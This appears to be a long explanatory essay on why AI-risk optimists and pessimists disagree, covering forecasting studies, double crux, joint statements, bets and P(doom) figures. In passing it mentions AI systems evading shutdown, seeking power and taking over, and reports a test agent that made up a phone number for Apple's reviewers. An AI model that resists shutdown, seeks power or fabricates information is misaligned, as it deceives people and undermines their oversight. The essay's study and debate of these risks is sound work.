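Elga also noticed that people in messy disputes rarely count their opponents as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so each already thinks the other's judgement is poor. Similarly, a doomer who thinks a critic is wrong about machine goals, the speed of progress and the competence of governments won't treat the critic's low estimate like a friend's sum when splitting a bill. It will seem more like the answer in another of Christensen's cases, where a friend says each person's share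 is $450, more than the whole bill. The critic may see an estimate of 20 per cent the same way.

### Is it a clash of worldviews?

Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that argument can't settle some disputes. People can argue productively only if they share enough background beliefs and ways of resolving questions. When those clash, neither side accepts the other's reasons as reasons, and they can only try to persuade each other by means other than argument. Richard Feldman replied in 2005 that rational people in that position can still suspend judgement. That option may suit philosophers better than parliaments, because a parliament that suspends judgement about AI is still deciding not to act yet.

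Sigal Samuel, a Vox journalist who trained in philosophy, believes the AI dispute is of this kind. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, she compares it to the drawing that can look like either a rabbit or a duck. When she read Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, doom seemed convincing. Then she read people who think AI is a normal technology, and they seemed convincing too, but she could never see both at once. She concludes that each side offers a worldview, an interlocking set of assumptions, evidence, methods for interpreting that evidence, ways of making predictions, and values.

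Samuel was comparing people who are nearly certain of doom with people who expect nothing truly catastrophic, but most of the experts in Katja Grace's surveys fall somewhere between. People can also argue about the separate parts of a worldview, as Samuel accepts when she recommends picking the stories apart. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares's case rests on three open questions: how hard it is to make an AI's goals match ours, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. These are questions of fact, though very hard ones to answer.

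### What podcast guests disagree about

If the trouble were mainly a clash of values, it should be visible in what people say. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for it in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Their latest version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. They had two language models independently break down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third model reconcile the results. Each premise was one of five kinds:

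- a definition
- a fact about the present
- a forecast
- a causal claim, about what leads to what
- an evaluation, about what is good or bad

They then paired optimistic conclusions about extinction with pessimistic ones from other speakers, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82 per cent of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs the models looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

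| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about facts and values, relative to how often they mentioned each. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on what will happen. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good AI systems to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, and that there's no second chance.

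The method can find clashes over values where they exist. The entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda told Fridman that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. In his own interview, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he thinks real human company is better. All the differences the models found between the two were about values.

The extinction results warrant caution because Fridman chose the guests, many of whom work in technology, and because three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to supply. The topic also leaves out how much risk is worth taking, a question where values matter more. Koçak and colleagues have good evidence that the guests' disagreement about the danger isn't mostly moral, but we can't infer much from it about disagreement over slowing down.

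### Eight weeks with the other side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough attempt to find out why people disagree about AI risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents agree in advance on how to test what divides them.

The organisers recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events over a year or two, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10 per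 cent.

Scott Alexander had suggested after the 2022 tournament that many participants hadn't really met the arguments about extinction before. This project gave them every chance to:

1. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.
2. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.
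3. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with somebody from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators joined most of the calls.
4. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions.
5. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of catastrophe.

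The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4, so news events explain much of even this small shift.

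By the end, the sceptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 2 per cent and the concerned group's from 2.4 to 55 per cent. Encouragingly, despite the gap between the medians, the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group almost agreed, while members of the same group differed enormously.

Many of the sceptics weren't complacent. One said that a 1 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'", and should lead to the same policy.

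The study had only 22 participants, so its medians don't reliably represent the views of forecasters or AI researchers in general. Open Philanthropy funded the project with a $150,000 grant, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. The sceptics weren't persuaded, which counts in the study's favour because a funder worried about AI had an interest in persuading them.

Commenters on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute argued about how much this failure means. One thought that a complicated argument that fails to persuade smart, careful people after many hours probably isn't very good. Another, who had taken part, answered that the organisers picked the sceptics because they were sceptical. That selection explains why the groups started so far apart, but it doesn't directly explain why they stayed there. But these sceptics had already been through one tournament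 without changing their minds, so the organisers had also picked people who were hard to persuade.

### Which events would change their minds?

A good crux has to be fairly likely as well as important. If AI killed a large number of people and then an even larger number, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3 per cent, more than ten times its starting level. But the sceptics thought this so unlikely by 2030 that they expected to learn very little from waiting to see. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted each change of mind by the chance of it happening.

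The table gives the median answers to some of their questions. For comparison, the medians at the start were 0.1 per cent for the sceptics and 25 per cent for the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics / concerned | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: sceptics / concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% |
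| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to making AI share human goals | 5% / 5% | 0.1% / 2% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 20% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become ten times more worried if superforecasters did, but their view wouldn't change at all if the safety researchers became less worried. Elga would predict much the same of people who don't regard their opponents as peers. This pattern needn't be tribal, since it's reasonable to assume that people whose judgement you trust had a good reason for changing their minds.

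The last row suggests that much of the public argument is about questions that would do little to settle the disagreement. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, even the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem should hardly have changed their estimates of the risk of extinction. Many other questions about AI's abilities and its effect on the economy were also poor cruxes. Both groups in the study gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work. A sceptic who expects AI that capable can accept every item on Alexander's list of Pinker's failed predictions and still doubt that AI will kill anyone.

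The question about evaluators was the best one for reducing disagreement. It had the largest expected effect for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, but even that effect was small. One pair was a sceptic at 0.2 per cent, whom the report calls Blake, and a concerned participant at 22.9 per cent, whom it calls Yael. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake would barely move and Yael would go up to 30.5, which would widen the gap. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael would go down to 19.4. Given the chance of each result, the gap of nearly 23 points would be expected to shrink by about one point.

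### The arithmetic of a stalemate

Bayes' rule helps explain why evidence closes the gap so slowly. Under this rule, you update your odds on a claim by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

To move from a 0.12 per cent probability of doom to 20 per cent, a sceptic needs evidence that is 208 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. This is because the odds rise from about 0.0012:1 to 0.25:1, a factor of 208. Eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if doom is coming, would be enough.

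But the concerned participant sees the same evidence. Multiplying their odds of 0.25 by 208 gives 52 to 1, or about 98 per cent. The sceptic is now at 20 per cent, where the concerned participant started, and the two are further apart in percentage points than before. If equally strong evidence pointed towards safety, the concerned participant would fall to 0.12 per cent and the sceptic to about 1 in 170,000. They would still disagree, but only by about 0.12 percentage points.

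This is why a quiet few years would do more for agreement than a frightening discovery. It also means that agreement isn't a fair measure of an argument's strength, since a very good argument can leave the two sides 78 points apart. Much more evidence would bring them to agree, as another 208-fold piece of evidence would take the sceptic to 98 per cent and the other participant above 99.9. But evidence this strong might come mainly from the catastrophe itself.

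The rules of probability also limit how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of learning something that raises their estimate above 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent risk already amounts to 0.1 per cent. So a doomer shouldn't take it as stubbornness when a critic says, "I doubt anything will change my mind much by 2030." This reasoning doesn't excuse a critic who says that nothing could ever change their mind.

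All this assumes that both people agree on how strong the evidence is, and they often don't. Some of the concerned participants thought it would be slightly good news if evaluators found dangerous abilities, because it would mean somebody was testing for them properly. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted such arguments and wanted real demonstrations. This is a disagreement about which premises to trust, so it isn't one of the five kinds of premise in the podcast study. It is perhaps the strongest evidence for Fogelin's kind of disagreement, though even here a demonstration would have moved both groups.

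### Closer over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including AI causing human extinction, halving the population or making people's lives miserable. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Someone who expects to have 400 years to prepare has little reason to support emergency measures now, even if they think the danger is real.

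The agreement is weaker than it looks, because a group that gives a list of disasters a 30 per cent chance may have different disasters in mind from a group that gives it 40. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the definition of catastrophe used for 2100. He thought it covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected, since AI could take power permanently and still leave many people alive in a booming economy. The organisers replied that changing the definition didn't remove the disagreement. When they asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of people within five years, the sceptics said 1 per cent and the concerned group said 32.

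### Double crux

Double crux is a way of looking for the claim that would change both people's minds. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed it, and Duncan Sabien described it on LessWrong in 2016. It works roughly like this:

1. Two people state their disagreement precisely enough to know what it would mean for each of them to be right.
2. Each looks for cruxes, claims that would change their own mind if they turned out to be wrong about them.
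3. They compare cruxes and look for one that they share but answer differently. This is the double crux.
4. They stop arguing about the original question and investigate the crux instead.

A doomer and a critic might agree to focus on whether engineers would catch a misbehaving AI before it did serious harm. The doomer would worry less if the answer were yes, and the critic would worry more if it were no. They can then investigate that question without either having to win the argument.

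There seems to be no controlled trial of double crux. The 2023 collaboration is probably the nearest thing to a test on this subject, and its result is discouraging because the groups' top five cruxes didn't overlap. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and whether AI would seek power. When cruxes differ like this, each person can fully answer the other's favourite objection without changing the other's mind. Finding this out is still worth an hour, because it saves people from arguing for years about a question that only one of them cares about.

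### Passing for an opponent

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. To take it, you answer questions as though you held your opponent's view. Judges who hold that view read your answers mixed with genuine ones, and you pass if they can't tell which are yours. This is harder than writing a summary your opponent accepts, because you also have to know what they find important and which arguments they would be embarrassed to use.

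At the end of the 2023 project, each side listed the best arguments for the other's position. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists and found that they matched well. The concerned participants knew that sceptics think extinction requires many separate things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that their opponents worry about fast progress, careless companies and machines that seek power as a means to other goals.

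One reader noticed, though, that the sceptics' version left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that *survival* requires many things to go right. The report quotes only one participant who made this argument, so it may not have been widely shared. But people who have never considered it are missing something important, because it is the natural reply to anyone who multiplies together the steps needed for doom, as Pinker did with his six links.

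Still, the groups understood each other fairly well and changed their views very little. Someone who can pass for an opponent is unlikely to attack a position nobody holds. But that skill gives them no reason to adopt the opponent's position, and it may make them more confident in their own, because they have heard the best case against it and were not persuaded.

### Long exchanges in writing

Doomers and their critics were debating in writing long before Alexander and Pinker. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might go from modest to overwhelming abilities in weeks or even hours, leaving everyone else behind. Hanson thought this misread history. Farming and industry sped up growth enormously, but the gains came from many small innovations that spread between people,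 so he didn't expect one project to overtake the rest of the world.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other. They debated in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as a book of several hundred pages in 2013. But they did separate how fast AI will improve from whether the improvement will be concentrated in one place, two questions that people still confuse. A reader can accept that progress will be very fast and still agree with Hanson that several rivals will keep pace with one another.

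In 2021 Yudkowsky had another long online chat discussion, this time with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Ngo took the danger seriously, so their views were much closer from the start. Yudkowsky argued that any AI good enough at finding plans for very hard problems would be dangerous, because effective planning brings a tendency to overcome obstacles. Ngo thought an AI might do useful scientific research without pursuing large goals of its own. He also wanted to know what Yudkowsky's general theory had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was missing a deep pattern that many examples pointed to.

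They didn't agree in the end either. Both were worried about AI, but they differed over how far to trust theory, much as the two groups of forecasters did two years later. That makes it less likely that the forecasters disagreed simply because they belonged to rival camps.

Long written exchanges are slow, and few people read them to the end. But writers have time to look things up, and years later anyone can still quote what they said. Most of the benefit probably goes to readers who haven't made up their minds, as Mill would have expected.

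### Writing down what both sides accept

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander and others, tried writing something with two of their opponents, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, like electricity or the internet.

The two sides had already debated several times. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side called their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and they think arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter after that. They wrote that the strongest response they could offer was everything they had ever published, which is candid but doesn't help a reader who has only an evening to read.

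In July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had talked to both sides, then drafted a list of what they had in common, and both teams rewrote it until everyone was satisfied. Asterisk published the result that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

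The most useful points of agreement are conditional. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also accept that if anyone builds and deploys it within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all. This leaves a much narrower disagreement about whether that will happen. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, because they think AI will have to learn from the real world, which takes time.

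They also agreed on enough policy that they could draft much of a bill together, though they disagree about whether AI is about to transform the world. Nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and not let it control anything critical. Companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should check their systems. Governments need their own experts, and should watch for any company that tries to automate AI research in secret.

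Some of the agreement was easy to reach. All of the authors think it "possible" that AI will beat human experts on today's benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but someone can think that possible and still very unlikely. They can also agree on something and be wrong. They all expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came less than a year after they published, though they may not have had mathematics in mind. They also chose one another, which affects how much they could agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor take AI seriously as a technology, and a critic who thinks it is mostly fraud might have signed on to very little.

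### Running the tests together

The joint statement promised further work on ways to tell which future is coming, and the most interesting newer attempt involves some of the same people. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduced a project called CRUX in 2026. Its 17 researchers have a range of expectations about AI. They give AI agents long, messy tasks in the real world and study what happens, rather than argue about benchmarks.

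In the first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded after two errors, one of which a person had to fix: it forgot where it kept the right login details, and it made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and the agent spent most of the rest checking whether Apple had approved it. An optimist and a pessimist about AI could each find support for their views in this result, but they would at least be discussing the same logs.

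Kapoor and colleagues admit that each experiment is a sample of one that others can't easily repeat. For the question of extinction, a greater limitation is that such tests measure what AI can do, which the 2023 forecasters mostly didn't regard as a crux. A test of whether an agent resists being switched off while working on another task would be more relevant to them. It would also help if everyone wrote down beforehand which result would surprise them, because results are easy to explain afterwards.

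Other researchers want to spend less time on forecasts and more on plans. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people need two things, a way of living alongside advanced AI that leaves them real control and enough stability between rival powers to build that way of living. They want to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies for achieving both. Someone who expects the crisis in 2045 could work on those strategies with someone who expects it in 2450, though they would probably disagree about how soon the strategies are needed.

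## How can the two sides hold each other to account?

Doomers and critics can hold each other to account for their predictions, how they describe their opponents, the material they share, and whether they correct their mistakes. All of these leave a record that others can check, but nobody will ever be able to score a forecast of human extinction, which is the claim that matters most.

Predictions are the easiest claims to check, as long as they specify an event, a date and a probability. A doomer who says AI could soon spin out of control, or a critic who says the bubble is bound to burst eventually, can repeat this for decades without being proved wrong.

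### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form, you count the event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the probability that the forecaster gave, and square the result. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

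Suppose a critic gives a 2 per cent chance that an AI agent will knock out a national power grid by the end of next year, and a doomer gives 30 per cent.

| | Critic (2%) | Doomer (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.0004 | 0.09 |

The critic scores slightly better if the grid stays up but much worse if it fails. One event proves little, but over many questions like this the doomer would score better if more than 16 per cent of the events happened (the midpoint between 2 and 30). The squaring also rewards honesty. A critic who privately believes 10 per cent but says 2 to look tough should expect a penalty of about 0.096, compared with 0.090 for telling the truth.

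The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this kind of scoring on a large scale. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics professionally. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that these experts barely beat chance and lost to simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Those who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and fame tended to go with worse forecasts.

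Tetlock also collected the excuses experts made for failed predictions. They said that they had been right but too early, that the event had nearly happened, or that something unforeseeable had got in the way. Both sides of the AI debate make similar excuses. A doomer says that the date has merely slipped, and a critic says that the test an AI has just passed never measured intelligence. Either could be right, but they would be easier to believe if they had said so beforehand.

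### Who has the better record on AI?

The best comparison comes from the 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and specialists, which preceded the eight-week project with sceptics and concerned experts. The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of the 38 were about AI's progress on tests, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

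| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the less worried group by more. Both forecast the Olympiad result poorly, and those percentages would earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. The four results are also not fully independent tests, because a general improvement in language models would raise AI's scores on all four.

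Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend, as Tetlock's pundits had been. People whose short-run forecasts were accurate were no more or less worried about extinction than people whose forecasts were poor. So a critic's poor record of predicting AI's abilities, such as Steven Pinker's, doesn't show that the doomers are right about extinction.

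In one survey, forecasters who were mostly worried about AI had a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines 421 forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent, close to the actual 40.7. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. Those who expected such AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the year's results did little to show which group was right.

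### How the authors of *AI 2027* marked their own work

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the speed in its scenario, on the measures for which it had made numerical predictions. It had expected the best model to score 85 per cent on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. It had imagined one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most two months. Its prediction for OpenAI's revenue was closer, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion.

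They also admitted that they had shared an incorrect graph of how quickly AI would become able to do longer programming tasks. Real progress was only 66 per cent as fast as the line they drew, though slightly ahead of a typical path from their actual model. The graph's forecast was therefore more dramatic than the model supported.

People who grade their own predictions have a lot of discretion. If the authors had averaged across individual predictions, they could have reported 75 or 84 per cent instead of 65. They averaged by category because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method.

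In their next grading, the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed. But this grading was less strict in one respect. They had dropped some of the older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which may explain part of the apparent improvement. They called public concern about AI their biggest error and wondered if they should have measured it differently. They may be right, but Tetlock's experts said similar things when their forecasts failed. They were more straightforward about China, where the scenario had the government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and this had not happened.

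It's better if outsiders grade each side's predictions. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's main predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade. The scorecard also listed what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later.

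Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has changed his forecasts often. In 2018 his answers implied an even chance of AI that matches top experts at nearly everything by about 2070. By the end of 2022 that date had moved to 2027. It was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and December 2030 by the following January. In April 2026 his team's forecasts moved earlier again, and Kokotajlo brought forward the date by which he expected AI to replace a laboratory's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

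People should revise forecasts when they learn something, though critics sometimes treat such changes as an admission of failure. But a forecaster who keeps changing the date may never have to answer for the old ones. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have published their old dates, so anyone can still score them. None of the grading so far tests the part of the scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone.

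### Betting on AI

A bet makes people pay for being wrong and forces them to agree on what they are arguing about. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that American output per person, after inflation, would grow by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho took the other side. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it should expect to gain if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound after a crash wouldn't count.

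Gary Marcus, the AI researcher who made fun of GPT-3's mistakes, has tried for years to get optimists to bet. In 2022 he and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa publicly offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet on when human-level AI would arrive (Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). Musk, who had suggested 2029, didn't accept. We can infer very little from his silence, because half a million dollars is a trivial sum to him and he ignores most people.

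Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, took up Marcus's offer of a bet in December 2024. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, from following the plot twists in a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. These odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has at least about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding, while Marcus only needs to think the chance is lower than that. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

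Both men have promised to donate the money whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Deciding who has won is harder, since reasonable judges could disagree about whether a novel is of "Pulitzer" calibre. The bet is also about what AI can do, so Brundage could win it without giving Marcus any reason to expect extinction.

### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on extinction can't work, because if the doomer is right, nobody will be left to pay or collect. The critic therefore has to pay first. The doomer can spend the money while there is still time, and pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

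The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky and published the terms (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If biological humans are still on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. If uncontrolled AI has wiped them out, Yudkowsky owes nothing.

Let p be the chance that AI wipes out humanity before 2030. Yudkowsky has $100 for certain and should expect to repay $200 × (1 − p), so he breaks even when p is 50 per cent. Someone should accept the money only if they think doom by 2030 is likelier than that. But most people would rather have money now than later, which lowers the break-even point. If Yudkowsky values money 2 per cent less for each year he has to wait, $100 in 2017 is worth as much to him as about $129 in 2030, and he breaks even when p is about 35 per cent.

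Interest rates cause a further problem. Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent, because at that rate $100 doubles in 13 years anyway. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends either. This objection is serious because if a bank would lend to Yudkowsky at less than 5.5 per cent above inflation, he would do better to borrow there, however sure he was that the world would end. Sumner did see some value in two prominent people going on record.

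Lower probabilities are even harder to detect. Someone who puts the chance of extinction over those 13 years at 10 per cent should agree to repay at most $111 for each $100, which is only 0.8 per cent interest a year. People accept bigger differences in interest rates between banks. So a bet like Caplan's may be a fair challenge to someone who says we will almost certainly be dead by 2030, but it can't be used to distinguish someone who believes the chance is 10 per cent from someone who believes it is 0.1 per cent.

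We can't even tell from this bet what Yudkowsky thought. He said it did not necessarily represent a strong view. He explained that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he wanted Caplan's luck working for the survival of the world. Caplan has since made a second bet on the same terms, paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation (Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

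### Is P(doom) a measurement?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger said he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent, which annoyed people who work with numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the figure sounds scientific and gives authority to "an otherwise wild claim". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described giving such estimates as making up a number because the question is too complicated. The notes to Pinker's November interview with Shermer include the question of where such "precise-sounding estimates" come from, and Pinker objects to putting numbers on doom at all.

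Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against basing policy on P(doom) figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They give three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. You can count similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. You can use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the chance of a huge asteroid from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Otherwise, you can only ask people to trust your judgement. Nothing like human extinction from AI has happened and no theory predicts it, so they conclude that P(doom) figures are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

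We can't tell from even a superforecaster's excellent record on elections whether their figure for extinction should be 1 per cent or 0.0001 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take about a trillion forecasts for their Brier scores to show reliably who was better, because an error of less than one percentage point becomes tiny when squared.

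P(doom) figures also mean different things to different people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) argues that most listeners assume an expert's probability came from an established procedure, as a rain forecast does. You would be angry with a financial adviser who told you there was a 0.05 per cent chance of losing everything and later admitted to guessing.

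*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stated probabilities let people see who is consistently accurate about AI progress. This is true, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of specific milestones. But they object most to forecasts of extinction, and stating probabilities doesn't help people see who is accurate about that.

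A better reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement about the risk, but hiding it. A minister who rejects a safety rule because the danger is "speculative" has decided that the danger is too small to justify the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They answered in part that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify it. That is a respectable principle about who has to make the case, but it can't be used to estimate the risk.

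Hubinger's figure is useful as a report of what he believes. It shows that he is far more worried than Yann LeCun, which readers couldn't tell if he had said only "I'm quite concerned". He could make clear that the figure is not a measurement by giving a range and explaining how he arrived at it. Critics who say the risk is negligible should also give a range and explain it, since some people would call a 1 per cent risk negligible and others would reserve the word for something like one in a billion.

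### What can stand in for extinction?

Scoring forecasts of extinction favours critics, because nobody can do it unless humanity survives. If people in 2101 score the P(doom) figures of the 2020s, a doomer who said 20 per cent will get a Brier score of 0.04, and a critic who said 0.12 per cent will get almost exactly zero (lower is better). The critic would win even if the doomer had been right about the odds and humanity had been lucky. Someone who cared only about the score should therefore say zero. For the same reason, another year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence against a forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

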